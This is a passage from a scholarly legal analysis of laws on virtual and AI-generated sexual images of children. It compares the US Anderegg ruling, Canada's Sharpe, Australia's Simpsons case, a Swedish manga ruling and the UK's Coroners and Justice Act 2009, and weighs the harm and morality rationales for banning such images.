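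The government drew one distinction that deserved a fuller answer. *Ashcroft* concerned images that need not be obscene, so Kennedy's reply to the enforcement argument assumed that the speech was lawful. Obscene images are not lawful speech, at least outside the home, so it isn't obvious that his reply applies to them. Lee answered mainly that the Supreme Court had already rejected these justifications, which is an understandable answer from a lower court.

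A better answer is probably that if *Stanley* gives people an independent right to keep obscene material at home, the state needs a compelling reason to override it. A speculative link to later crimes by other people doesn't seem any more compelling when the picture is obscene. But the Supreme Court is free to weigh the matter differently, since it has never considered virtual images that are both obscene and privately kept.

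The ruling's protection for obscene virtual images kept at home is binding only in the Seventh Circuit.

| Kind of image | Selling or sending it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Made by abusing a real child | Crime (*Ferber*) | Crime (*Osborne*) |
| Virtual and obscene | Crime (section 1466A) | Protected (*Stanley*, as applied in *Anderegg*) |
| Virtual but not obscene | Protected (*Ashcroft*) | Protected (*Ashcroft*) |
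| Obscene, showing only adults | Crime (obscenity laws) | Protected (*Stanley*) |

### Making what one may keep

The other three counts stand because they involve more than keeping obscene images. *Stanley* gives no right to send obscene material to anyone, so the distribution and transfer charges were never in much doubt. The production charge is less straightforward. According to Pfefferkorn, the district judge reasoned that *Stanley* was about possession and did not mention production, and that the Supreme Court had not extended it in 55 years. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on the production charge because the government had appealed only the possession ruling.

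If the district judge is right, a man who generates an obscene image on his own laptop and shows it to nobody commits a crime by making it but not by keeping it. Pfefferkorn finds this reassuring because prosecutors still have enough legal tools. It also means that the home gives little legal protection in practice, since someone who downloads the image can be charged with receiving it, as Seaton was, and someone who makes it can be charged with producing it.

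*Stanley* reasoned that the state has no business with a man's private thoughts. That is hard to square with letting him keep another person's obscene film at home while punishing him for making a picture for himself, which is surely closer to his own thoughts. The risk that the picture will leave the house does not explain the difference, since the film could leave it too. The district judge's argument from silence does not settle the matter, and Anderegg could raise the issue again if a jury convicts him.

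### Two judges ask for guidance

Lee also wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for further guidance on virtual material, should a suitable case arise. Judge Joshua Kolar joined it, but the third judge, Pryor, did not. Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles*, a French news report, cites the American law professor Mary Anne Franks, who thinks the panel merely applied old precedent and that it is uncommon for appeals judges to make such a request. The report adds that the government could still take the case to the Supreme Court.

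Most of the concurrence concerns enforcement. Lee recalled that O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen a day when computer images might make the laws against images of real children unenforceable. "According to some experts, that day may have arrived", he wrote. He cited testimony that AI-generated images are adding to the workload of police who handle abuse reports, and a warning that offenders may disguise photographs of real children as computer images.

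The risk that real abuse images will be passed off as computer-generated is serious, and the ruling makes it somewhat worse. Section 1466A had let prosecutors avoid arguing about whether a realistic image showed a real child, because possessing an obscene image was illegal either way. In the Seventh Circuit, they can no longer avoid that argument when a defendant only kept images at home. They must now prove that the child is real, or find evidence that the defendant received, made or shared the images.

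Still, Thomas had wanted evidence that prosecutions were actually failing, and the concurrence names no defendant who went free by claiming that real photographs were artificial. *Anderegg* is also a poor case for testing the argument, because the government conceded that the images showed no real child.

Lee also suggested an argument that the government had not raised. Researchers have found abuse images in a dataset used to train image models, so he thought demand for AI-generated material might increase demand for the real material that models learn from. That would revive the market argument from *Osborne*, but Lee said the record was too thin to assess it. Like the enforcement argument, it concerns injury to real children. Neither judge suggested that private possession might be punishable because the images are vile, although section 1466A applied to Anderegg only on the assumption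 that they were obscene.

### Proposals to change the rule

Since the ruling, several commentators have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but they don't all want the same change. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Lyons (2026) says that the 2002 Justices could not have imagined AI-generated abuse material at this scale and that their reasoning needs at least another look. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, by the campaign group PACT, also urges the Court to revisit its "dial-up-era jurisprudence". It stresses that the output of image models draws on the existing pictures they learn from.

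In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) writes that *Anderegg* shows the Court needs to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law. The exception in his title is presumably the one for private possession.

If the Court abandoned *Ashcroft*, the state could again ban images that are not obscene, which would revive the worries about serious films. A narrower course would be to keep *Ashcroft* and exclude obscene images of minors from *Stanley*. That would restore the charge against Anderegg without threatening any work of serious value. But the Court could not justify the exclusion just by calling the images repugnant, because *Stanley* protects repugnant material. It would have to find that private possession endangers real children or prevents the police from protecting them, and the Seventh Circuit found the government's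 evidence for both inadequate.

Legislators have even fewer options. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* (2024) describes a state bill that its drafters limited to obscene images because a wider ban would have conflicted with *Ashcroft*. That limit raised a problem under *Stanley* instead. Broadening the definition of obscenity would not help either. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Redefining Obscenity* (2025) criticises bills by Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mary Miller that would, by its account, treat any depiction of sex meant to arouse as obscene. Even if the courts accepted that definition, people could still keep the material at home.

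Evan Lenow, president of the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, a Southern Baptist body, makes a more openly moral case. He told Baptist Press, in a report carried by Pathway, that the law should ban AI-generated sexual images of children whether or not they represent real individuals. He describes a threat to "human dignity and societal decency", but concedes that children may not have been physically harmed. He focuses on intent, saying that people make and view such images "with the intent of believing they are real".

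This is a coherent reason to condemn the viewer, and many people who support the bans probably feel something like it. It fits photorealistic images much better than cartoons, since nobody who looks at a cartoon intends to believe it is a photograph. But punishing private possession for this reason makes the crime depend on what a man imagines while he looks at a picture in his own house. Lenow would have to persuade the Justices to give up the central idea of *Stanley*, or explain why the state may punish this fantasy but not other cruel ones.

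## Imaginary children in the courts of Canada, Australia and Sweden

In section 1466A, the US Congress specified that the minor depicted need not exist. Britain's later ban also mentions imaginary children. Legislators in Canada, New South Wales and Sweden were less explicit. They banned sexual images of a "person" or a "child" below a certain age, and judges had to decide whether that person must be real.

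Ordinary language doesn't settle whether a picture of a child must show a real child. A portrait of Napoleon needs a real Napoleon, but a picture of a unicorn doesn't need a real unicorn, and "a picture of a child" can be read either way. The judges decided mainly by asking what the law was for, so their answers depended on which reason for the ban they accepted.

### A "person" in Canadian law

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) began when customs officers seized computer discs of written stories from John Robin Sharpe and police later seized books, manuscripts and photographs from his home. Prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography and with possessing it for distribution or sale. Before his trial, he challenged the ban on simple possession as a violation of the freedom of expression guaranteed by the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. He accepted that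 the state could ban some of this material to protect children, but argued that the law went too far. The trial judge agreed with him, as did the British Columbia Court of Appeal, where one judge wrote that a ban on merely possessing expressive material "bears the hallmark of tyranny".

The Canadian Parliament's 1993 definition of child pornography covered any image of explicit sexual activity involving a "person" who was under eighteen or was portrayed that way. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for six of the nine Supreme Court judges, read "person" to include imaginary human beings, so the ban extended to cartoons, drawings and computer composites.

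McLachlin reasoned from the law's purpose, which she took to be targeting material that poses a reasoned risk of harm to children. She thought the available evidence suggested that such material can be harmful whether or not it depicts actual children. She added that computers had made it very difficult to tell a real person from an invented one. She admitted that the word "person" means a real person elsewhere in the same section of the Criminal Code.

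An imaginary child has no date of birth, so a court also needs a way to decide its age. McLachlin asked whether a reasonable observer would see the figure as under eighteen. The artist's intention and the owner's belief don't matter, because an abuser can use the picture to seduce a child whatever the artist intended.

The law treated writing more leniently than drawings. It covered a text only if the text actively encouraged sexual crimes against children, so McLachlin thought it did not cover novels such as *Lolita*. The harm rationale doesn't easily explain this difference, since a vivid story about an imaginary child might feed the same fantasies as a drawing. McLachlin reasoned that Parliament had left out some material that might pose a risk, out of respect for free expression.

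### Reasoned apprehension of harm

The Charter lets the government limit a right if it can justify the limit. Canadian judges test the justification in stages, following *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The government must have a pressing aim, and the law must be rationally connected to it. The law must also restrict the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and its benefits must outweigh its harms.

The trial judge had found little scientific evidence that possessing the images leads to abuse. McLachlin thought he had demanded too much proof. She applied the standard from *R. v. Butler* (1992), an obscenity case in which the court had accepted a "reasoned apprehension of harm" in place of concrete proof. Parliament needed only enough evidence, supplemented by common sense and inference, to make it reasonable to fear that possession causes abuse.

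The government claimed five links between possession and abuse. The last column of the table shows whether each would still hold for an image with no real child in it.

| Claimed link | What the majority made of the evidence | Holds without a real child? |
|---|---|---|
| The images make abuse seem normal to the viewer | Not strong, but sufficient | Yes |
| They fuel fantasies that incite offenders | Studies conflict, but sufficient | Yes |
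| Possession charges lead police to makers and distributors | A useful side effect | Possibly |
| Abusers use the images to groom children | Clear and uncontradicted | Yes |
| Abusers hurt children to make the images | Conclusive | No |

So the strongest argument for the ban does not apply to drawings. The argument about grooming does, but the state can punish grooming directly. McLachlin replied that only a ban on private possession attacks the problem "squarely", because it also addresses the effect of private viewing on the viewer. The case against drawings therefore depends heavily on the first two links, where the evidence was weakest.

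Some studies of fantasy linked highly erotic material to offences, while others suggested that pornography might reduce offending by giving people a substitute satisfaction. The trial judge had concluded that he could not say whether the net effect was harmful. McLachlin answered that disagreement among scientists did not defeat the case for the law, because human behaviour is hard to study and judges should not demand more proof than the subject allows.

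Canada's standard, a reasoned apprehension of harm, makes the most difference when nobody knows whether virtual images lead to abuse. Under that uncertainty, the government can ban the images in Canada but not in the United States, where Justice Kennedy demanded a stronger causal link in *Ashcroft* a year after the Canadian decision. The Canadian approach seems attractive if a ban can't endanger children, because a mistaken ban would then only deprive some people of pictures, while mistakenly allowing the images might lead to a child's abuse. But if some people use drawings as a substitute for abuse, banning them might also put children at risk, and the standard would then give a reason against the ban as well as for it.

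McLachlin was more cautious about accepting help to the police as a justification. The Criminal Lawyers' Association warned that governments could justify almost any violation of rights by saying that it helps to catch other criminals. McLachlin left open whether that reason could be enough by itself, because she had already found others. Her remark about the difficulty of recognising computer images therefore supports her reading of "person", but she did not test whether that difficulty could justify the ban.

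### The drawing nobody else sees

On McLachlin's reading, a man who made a sexual drawing of an imaginary child and showed it to nobody would be committing a crime. The law also covered teenagers who kept intimate pictures of themselves. She thought both results went too far, and the majority read two exceptions into the law. One protects any writing or image that the accused alone created and alone holds, exclusively for personal use. The other protects recordings of lawful sexual activity, if everyone shown has consented and the recording stays private.

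McLachlin exempted drawings that people make and keep for themselves because most of the ways they could endanger children do not apply when the artist is the only viewer. Making the drawing exploits no child. It is unlikely to corrupt its maker's attitudes, since the idea came from him. Because he keeps it private, others have little opportunity to use it for grooming.

Chief Justice McLachlin accepted that a private drawing carried some risk, since it might reinforce the maker's attitudes a little or fall into the hands of someone who would use it to harm a child. But she thought banning it would do unusually serious harm, because people often work out what they think by putting it on paper. Punishing someone for possessing his own private musings, she wrote, comes "perilously close to criminalizing the mere articulation of thought". The ban failed at the last stage of the *Oakes* test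 because the risk was too small to justify something near to thought control.

Two identical drawings can therefore have different legal status. If a man draws one and buys the other from a friend, he may legally keep the one he drew but could go to prison for possessing the one he bought. This distinction makes sense under the harm rationale, since the bought drawing has already circulated and may have given him new ideas. But it makes no sense under the character rationale, because a man who imagines and draws such a scene is surely at least as depraved as one who buys it.

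McLachlin's reasoning is weakest on fantasy. She explains why a man's own drawing probably won't change his attitudes, but not why it would fuel his fantasies any less than someone else's drawing would. A picture made to his own taste might even fuel them more. Unless fantasy matters much less than her list of links between possession and harm suggests, the exception depends mainly on the value of private thought.

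The exceptions also cover making the material. Otherwise, McLachlin pointed out, someone could lawfully possess his own drawing and still face prosecution for creating it. American courts have left Steven Anderegg in that position, and the Canadian rule is more coherent. It is less clear whether the rule would protect an image from an AI model. The court described the exception as covering work created "through the efforts of a single individual", and a model trained on other people's pictures may produce things its user had never imagined.

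McLachlin also read the 1993 law's defence of artistic merit broadly, as protecting anything that may reasonably be viewed as art, however crude. Once the accused pointed to some evidence of artistic merit, prosecutors had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. She refused to require that the work meet community standards or pose no risk to children, since Parliament had evidently decided that artistic value could outweigh such a risk. The court upheld the ban with its new exceptions and sent all the charges against Sharpe to trial.

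### Harm without anyone harmed

Justices L'Heureux-Dubé, Gonthier and Bastarache would have upheld the ban without exceptions. They held that the images harm children merely by existing, because degrading representations violate children's dignity and equality. They conceded that nobody can measure this harm, but said it can be inferred from the content. They also held that Parliament has the right to make moral judgments when it defines crimes.

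The three judges call this harm, but it is hard to fit into Feinberg's definition, because a drawing that never leaves its maker's desk doesn't set back the interests of any particular child. They could reply that children as a group have an interest in equal respect, which degrading images erode. That is plausible for images that circulate widely, and Congress made a similar claim in 1996. But a drawing that only its maker sees can hardly affect how society sees children, so condemning it seems to rest more on the character rationale than on harm.

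McLachlin said that the government had not relied on harm to society's attitudes, and she treated any improvement in those attitudes as a welcome by-product of protecting children. If the majority had accepted the minority's broader idea of harm, it would probably have struggled to justify its exceptions.

### The Simpsons in New South Wales

The Australian case *McEwen v Simmons* (2008) tested how little a figure can resemble a real child and still count as one in law. Alan John McEwen had sexual parodies of the American cartoon *The Simpsons* on his computer that included the family's children. A Sydney magistrate convicted him under section 91H(3) of the New South Wales Crimes Act and section 474.19 of the federal Criminal Code, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases* explains. According to the Irish Examiner's *Simpsons-style cartoon is child porn*, he was fined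 A$3,000 and had to enter a two-year good-behaviour bond for each offence.

On appeal, McEwen's lawyers argued that the characters "plainly and deliberately" departed from the human form, according to The Beat, a comics news site. Justice Michael Adams of the state's Supreme Court agreed that they did in some respects, but ruled that they could still be persons under the law. The Independent's *Simpsons 'child porn' decision says cartoons are people too* reports that he applied this reading to both the state and federal offences.

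The headline is misleading, because Adams did not decide that Bart Simpson exists or has rights. According to the passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Child pornography laws in Australia*, a fictional character "may nevertheless be the depiction of a person". Adams took the unicorn view, on which a picture can depict a person even if that person does not exist. He also stretched this view further than McLachlin needed to, because he applied it to characters who are yellow and have four fingers on each hand.

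Adams's reasons were again about harm, but to other children. Net Family News, relaying a BBC report, says he thought the legislation was meant to stop the exploitation and abuse of real children. Chortle's *Simpsons cartoon 'is child porn'* (2008) quotes him as saying that the cartoons could "fuel demand for material that does involve the abuse of children". The American government made a similar claim about markets in *Ashcroft*, but the claim is much weaker here. A collector might conceivably treat a photorealistic image as interchangeable with a photograph, but a crude parody of a television comedy is not a substitute for either. Adams's argument requires people to acquire the taste from the cartoon and then look for real abuse material. That may happen, but the link to abuse is much less direct than when someone buys a photograph and so pays an abuser.

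The difference between real and imaginary children also mattered at sentencing. The Beat reports that the magistrate said McEwen would have gone to jail if the images had involved real children. Adams likewise said that creating such images would be among the most serious crimes if the people in them were real. This fits the harm rationale fairly well, since a remote risk deserves a lighter sentence than an actual injury. But the offence has the same name in both cases, so a criminal record for "possessing child pornography" doesn't show whether the child was real or a character such as Bart Simpson.

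### The Swedish manga case

According to *Manga Cop-Out at the Swedish Supreme Court* (2016), published by CBLDF, an American group that defends comics, all pornography was legal in Sweden from 1971 to 1980. Parliament then outlawed producing and distributing sexual images of children, and banned possession in 1999.

In 2010 a district court convicted a Swedish translator of manga, or Japanese comics, for 51 drawings on his computer. It fined him 25,000 kronor, about $3,900 at the time (Loo 2012, *Swedish Manga Translator's Child Porn Charges Overturned*). An appeal court upheld the conviction for 39 of the drawings and reduced the fine to 5,600 kronor.

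The Swedish Supreme Court, Högsta domstolen, acquitted him of everything in June 2012. Its judgment, *B 990-11* (2012), states that the figures, though fantasies, are human beings and children, and that the drawings are pornographic. News reports, however, said the judges had found that the drawings were not child pornography. The Swedish judges therefore agreed with Adams on the question that decided McEwen's appeal. They then asked whether it was constitutional to punish someone for having the drawings.

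To answer that, they went back to the government bills behind the law. The bills gave three reasons for banning images of child abuse and two for including drawings. One was that an artist might have used a living child as a model, but the main one was that pornographic images of children violate children in general. When Parliament banned possession, the government added that people might use the images to lure children into sexual acts. The Swedish statute already contained McLachlin's first exception, because legislators had exempted drawings that people make themselves and don't intend to make available to others.

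The judges held that the offence clearly covered one of the 39 drawings, which showed a child with lifelike features. They found that the other 38 could not be mistaken for any real child, so the interests that justified the law were much weaker for those drawings. They noted that the European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers only realistic images. They thought it unclear whether the Swedish offence extended to the 38, and interpreted it in light of the constitutional freedoms of expression and information.

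The Swedish test is similar to the Canadian one. A conviction would have limited the translator's freedom to receive information. That limit had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, the protection of children, but it went further than the aim required. The judges found it obvious that no real abuse lay behind the drawings, and they did not think the danger that such drawings could be used to lure children justified so wide a ban. They also noted that manga has deep roots in Japanese culture and that the constitution requires particular regard for freedom in cultural matters. They therefore read the offence as not covering possession of these 38 drawings.

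Their answer on children in general is the most important part of the ruling. Without rejecting the idea that a picture can violate children as a group, they said that the violation is much smaller when a drawing is unrealistic, because people are much less likely to identify real children with it. They added that the mere existence of such drawings hardly justifies so great a limit on freedom. They thus weighed dignity against freedom, whereas the Canadian minority had treated any degrading image as a violation of dignity.

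Marekovic (2012), in *Fiktiv barnpornografi*, a law thesis at Lund University, observes that the reasons given for criminalising such images never explain what protecting children in general means. It could mean preventing contempt for children from spreading, which relies on a claim about harm that researchers could investigate. Or it could mean protecting children from insult, which is closer to the offence rationale, although most children will never know that the drawings exist.

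*Det finns ingen yttrandefrihet* ("There is no freedom of expression"), a commentary on the ruling, criticizes the distinction between the 38 drawings and the 39th. It compares the Swedish judges to Potter Stewart, the American justice who said he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. The criticism seems right, since the judgment says that one child's features look real without saying how realistic is too realistic, which gives little guidance to an artist who wants to stay within the law.

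The lifelike drawing didn't lead to a conviction either. Swedish law excuses possession that is justifiable in the circumstances, and the translator was an expert on Japanese culture who had lived in Japan and had many manga drawings on his computer. The judges thought it justifiable for him to possess one drawing that would otherwise have been illegal.

The Swedish defendant might have been acquitted in Canada too, but on different grounds. The Swedish judges said that the drawings were hardly clear examples of art, though some had artistic features. Under McLachlin's reading of the 1993 law, any objectively established artistic value, however small, was enough for a defence. The two courts differ more sharply over a man who buys a crude cartoon with no artistic value. McLachlin's majority allowed Canada to punish him, while the Swedish ruling probably protects him.

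### The Budapest Convention and its "subculture"

The Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, draws roughly the same line as the Swedish judges. Its definition of child pornography includes "realistic images" of minors but not obvious cartoons, and governments may opt out of covering realistic images. The treaty's official explanatory report acknowledges that such images might not show a real child. It justifies banning them on the ground that people might use them to encourage or seduce children into taking part in sexual acts, and that they therefore form part of a "subculture" favouring child abuse.

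The seduction argument is the familiar one about grooming. The word "subculture" adds the claim that people who share such images may reassure one another that abuse is acceptable. This claim is more specific than a worry about society's attitudes, and researchers could test it by studying whether members of these groups go on to offend. If they don't, the only remaining objection is that the group's tastes are vile, and governments would be punishing people for associating with one another.

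The subculture argument doesn't justify limiting the treaty to realistic images, because a community of abusers could bond over cartoons just as easily. It also doesn't justify punishing someone who draws a picture and never shows it to anyone, because he isn't sharing anything with a subculture.

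## The United Kingdom's ban on prohibited images of children

Judges in Canada, Australia and Sweden had to decide whether laws about children covered imaginary ones, but the British Parliament settled the question in the statute. Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it a crime to possess "a prohibited image of a child", and under section 65 this includes an image of an imaginary child. The offence came into force in April 2010 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. Section 62 was still part of the Act in July 2026.

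### What makes an image prohibited

Prosecutors have to prove three things about the image. It must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been made solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must either focus solely or principally on a child's genital or anal area, or show one of six listed kinds of sexual act with or in front of a child. And it must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

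The jury decides whether an image is pornographic by looking at it. Antoniou (2013) explains in *Possession of prohibited images of children* that neither the maker's actual intention nor the owner's arousal matters. If the image is part of a series, such as the panels of a graphic novel, the jury must consider the whole series, so a panel that would be pornographic on its own may be lawful as part of a story.

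The law lists the acts precisely, but it covers more than ministers had suggested. The Home Office, the ministry that proposed the ban, said it was worried about depictions of "serious child sexual abuse". Yet an image can qualify by focusing on part of the body without showing any act, and in some of the listed acts the child is only a bystander.

Antoniou, following official guidance, gives "obscene" its dictionary meaning and treats "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of obscenity. The Obscene Publications Act 1959, which governs publishing, instead defines a work as obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience. Ost, in *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography*, doubts that the obscenity requirement will exclude many images. A jury that has already found an image to be pornographic and to show one of the listed acts will probably also find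 it disgusting.

Under the Act, a child is anyone under eighteen. A drawn figure has no age, so it counts as a child if the predominant impression is that it is one, even if some of its physical features are not a child's. Antoniou says this stops people escaping the law by giving the figure a tail or some other non-human feature. He also points out that nobody has explained how a jury would tell a drawing of a seventeen-year-old from a drawing of an eighteen-year-old. A caption giving the character's age as twenty would probably not change this, because the test is the impression the image gives.

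The Act exempts films and other video works that the British Board of Film Classification has certified. The exemption covers the whole recording, even if one scene would otherwise be a prohibited image. It does not cover an extract that must reasonably be assumed to have been made for sexual arousal.

Other works of art have no exemption. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, the government had promised to take care that the law would leave out legitimate art and items of historical interest. Antoniou thinks the pornography requirement achieves this. The film board was less sure, and Ost reports that it asked for a "public good" defence, citing Greek and Roman pottery that may have been made to arouse. A museum could presumably show a legitimate reason for owning such pottery, but a private collector might struggle, because the official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* describe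 the legitimate-reason defence as covering people whose "legitimate business" gives them a reason.

### What counts as possession

Section 62 applies even if the owner never bought, shared or downloaded the image. Canada and Sweden exempt drawings that people make and keep for themselves, but Britain does not. Ost reports that Jenny Willott, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions, Keir Starmer, whether she would commit the offence by scrawling a pornographic image on a piece of paper. He said he anticipated that she would.

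The Act does not define possession, so Antoniou turns to appeal rulings on a similar offence, the possession of extreme pornography. In the most useful case, police stopped a man named Cheung with a bag of counterfeit DVDs. Underneath them were eight pornographic discs that he said he had not known about. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had to prove that the discs were in his custody or control and that he knew he had the things in the bag, but not that he knew what the discs showed. If they had to prove that too, the law's separate defence for people who have not seen an image would be pointless.

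According to Antoniou, a person no longer possesses an image that he has deleted and cannot retrieve, even if a police laboratory could recover it from his hard disk. Someone with the skill and software to restore the file may still possess it, so two people with identical computers can be in different legal positions. Viewing images without keeping them was another gap. According to The Register's *UK 'bad' pics ban to stretch?* (2009), Willott raised the problem of streamed images with Starmer, whose replies suggested to the reporter that ministers might make viewing a crime.

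Once prosecutors have proved possession, the defendant can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, one of three defences:

- He had a legitimate reason for having the image.
- He had not seen it and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was prohibited.
- Somebody sent it to him unasked, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The defences match those for indecent photographs, with one omission. The older laws have a defence for married couples and those in enduring family relationships, so in some circumstances a man may keep an indecent photograph of his seventeen-year-old wife. The 2009 Act extended that defence to realistic computer images but gave section 62 no equivalent. An obscene drawing of the same woman could therefore be a crime where a photograph is not. The omission is probably an oversight, since a lawmaker thinking mainly about harm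 to her would not have chosen that result.

### The heavier law on pseudo-photographs

Section 62 does not apply to photographs or to anything that looks like one. The Protection of Children Act 1978 punishes making and distributing indecent photographs of children, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 punishes possessing them. In 1994 Parliament extended both Acts to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs however they were made. In 2008 it added tracings and other images derived from photographs. Antoniou suggests imagining the image printed out. If it would look like a photograph, the two Acts apply, and they carry heavier penalties than section 62. On that test they also cover realistic pictures from AI models, and the owners of such pictures have no equivalent of the American right to keep obscene material at home.

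| | Photographs and pseudo-photographs | Other prohibited images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Indecent | Pornographic, in a listed category, and obscene |
| Longest sentence for possession | Five years | Three years |
| Making or distributing | Up to ten years | No separate offence in the 2009 Act; the Obscene Publications Act covers publishing |

The difference in penalties between the two columns can be larger than the difference in their maximum sentences for possession. In *Freedom of Expression in Cyberspace and the Coroner's and Justice Act 2009*, Johnson (2010) explains that courts soon treated downloading an image as "making" it. Someone who saves a pseudo-photograph from the internet can therefore face the ten-year maximum for making, while someone who saves a cartoon faces a maximum of three years.

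The Home Office justified the lower sentence by saying that drawings "do not depict actual abuse of a real victim". That is also true of a pseudo-photograph made wholly by computer, which carries the same maximum as a photograph of a rape. The maximum sentence therefore depends on whether an image looks real, regardless of whether a child was hurt. The enforcement rationale could explain this, but concern for the victim could not.

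Antoniou notes that because the two laws are separate, a defendant charged under section 62 could argue that his image is actually a pseudo-photograph, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it isn't. This argument would be reckless, since winning it would amount to admitting a more serious crime.

### The government's case for the ban

The Home Office published its proposal in April 2007 in a joint consultation paper with the Northern Ireland Office and the Scottish Executive (Police Professional, *Consultation on the Possession of Non-Photographic Visual Depictions of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2007). Publishing obscene drawings was already a crime, but owning them was not. Pinsent Masons' *Government proposes expanded child porn definitions* says police often found such images alongside photographs in raids, but could not prosecute the owners or confiscate the images.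 Ministers asked whether to amend the existing law, create a new offence or do nothing (The Register, *UK gov mulls child porn changes*, 2007).

The consultation paper, which Ost quotes at length, argued that abusers could use the images to groom children, and that the images could "fuel abuse of real children" by reinforcing the feelings of potential abusers. It admitted that the government was "unaware of any specific research" into whether looking at the images was linked to offences against children, but said that police and children's welfare organisations believed the images "legitimize and reinforce" inappropriate views of children. The paper also conceded that drawings do not harm real children in the way that taking photographs does, and it predicted very few prosecutions.

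Police and charities who work with abused children may well know things that researchers have not yet measured, and their belief deserves some weight. But they rarely encounter people who own drawings and never touch a child, so they are poorly placed to say whether the drawings add to the danger to children.

A 2008 government statement, published in Scoop's *UK To Make All Obscene Images Of Children Illegal*, said the target was "obscene, and often very realistic, images of child sexual abuse". The Act doesn't mention realism. Johnson compares it with a 2008 law on extreme pornography, which applies only if a reasonable person would think the people or animals shown were real. Parliament used much of that law's language in section 62 but left out this condition. Johnson concludes that the usual argument about proof can't be made for section 62.

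In January 2009 Jack Straw, the cabinet minister responsible for the bill, presented the offence as the next step in protecting children from sexual abuse. In the same debate, Ost notes, he said the government wanted the law to cover whatever Parliament and the public regard as "obscene, objectionable and extremely pornographic and corrupting". According to the notes published with the bill, such images can desensitise viewers to abuse, and a ban would make clear that abuse is not acceptable.

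George Howarth, an MP on the committee examining the bill, thought it "self-evident" that a man who gets gratification from drawings may be only a short step from turning to real children. Willott replied that Parliament was legislating without evidence. She warned that a ban could put children at greater risk if drawings served some people as a release. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said the government had given "no concrete evidence" that the offence was needed, and found it too loosely defined.

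Another minister, Maria Eagle, gave a more practical reason for punishing owners. She said the images came mainly through the internet, often from publishers abroad whom British police could not reach, so the government could control them only by acting against the people who received them. This resembles Justice White's argument about sellers in *Ferber*, but it assumes that the images are worth suppressing. To justify that assumption, White could point to a crime committed in making every film, whereas Eagle had to rely on the disputed claims about grooming and desensitisation.

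### Harm or morality

Ost asks whether section 62 concerns harm or morality. The Act's words "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" suggest that the wrong is offence to others. Like Feinberg, she thinks a private act does not usually wrong people who are offended just by knowing about it. Feinberg made an exception for people whom the act insults, and Ost gives the example of a gay person who learns that others are making hateful speeches about gay people in private. Adults who are revolted by a drawing of a child are upset on behalf of children or because the drawing violates their principles, so the exception does not normally apply to them. Ost thinks it might apply to adults who were abused as children.

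The word "obscene" suggests instead that the aim is to prevent corruption. The 1959 Act targets publishers who corrupt their audience, but a man who keeps a drawing private is its only audience, and if he drew it, he already had the idea. Ost finds a possible answer in *DPP v Whyte* (1972), where Lord Wilberforce said that the 1959 Act also protects "the less innocent from further corruption". On this view, a man might corrupt himself further by drawing what he imagines. Ost doubts that this happens, and argues that punishing him to prevent it would be paternalistic in any case.

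Ost argues that the harm rationale fits drawings of real children, but it is harder to apply to images that depict no real child. In response to the argument that such images could be used for grooming, she notes that showing a child a sexual image is very probably already a crime under the Sexual Offences Act 2003. She takes more seriously the claim that the images teach people to see children as sexual objects. That claim could justify punishing those who make and spread them, even without proof that any particular child suffered, but she does not think it justifies punishing people who merely own them, because they spread nothing.

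Ost's reading of the vocabulary is not decisive, because legislators can ban something as dangerous and still use moral words to mark off the serious cases. Ost herself notes that the government chose obscenity over indecency to keep milder drawings outside the law. It is better to compare what the Act covers with the dangers that ministers described. The danger of grooming depends on how somebody uses an image, but the test in section 62 is why the image must have been produced. The Act can therefore miss a mild cartoon that an abuser shows to a child and still cover an obscene sketch kept in a locked drawer. It fits better with the danger that images will strengthen a man's own feelings, because it covers those most likely to arouse him.

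Ost proposes replacing the possession offence with one that covers creating and distributing the images. This would exempt people who only possess them, but it would still criminalise people who draw them for themselves and show nobody, though they spread harmful attitudes no more than possessors do. By her own reasoning, the offence should cover only distribution.

### Section 62 in use

In the early figures that Antoniou collected, the Crown Prosecution Service recorded 21 offences that reached a first hearing in the financial year 2010–11 and 179 in 2011–12. The Ministry of Justice recorded no convictions in 2010 and six people convicted in 2011. These figures do not show that most cases failed, because the prosecutors counted offences while the ministry counted people, the twelve-month periods differed, and one defendant can face many charges. Antoniou argues that a law expected to produce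 very few prosecutions could hardly meet the "pressing social need" that ministers claimed. Ost seems fairer in holding that rare prosecutions are no objection to the offence if possession does cause serious harm.

In September 2012 the Conservative MP Sir Paul Beresford asked leave to introduce a bill extending section 62 to written material about children, as Hansard's *Coroners and Justice (Amendment)* (2012) records. Antoniou quotes the argument that such writing "fuels the phantasies" of paedophiles. The bill ran out of time. Ost had predicted such a proposal two years earlier, arguing that a law based on disgust has no obvious stopping point. The argument from fantasy has the same problem, since if it justifies banning drawings, it is hard to see why it would not also justify banning stories.

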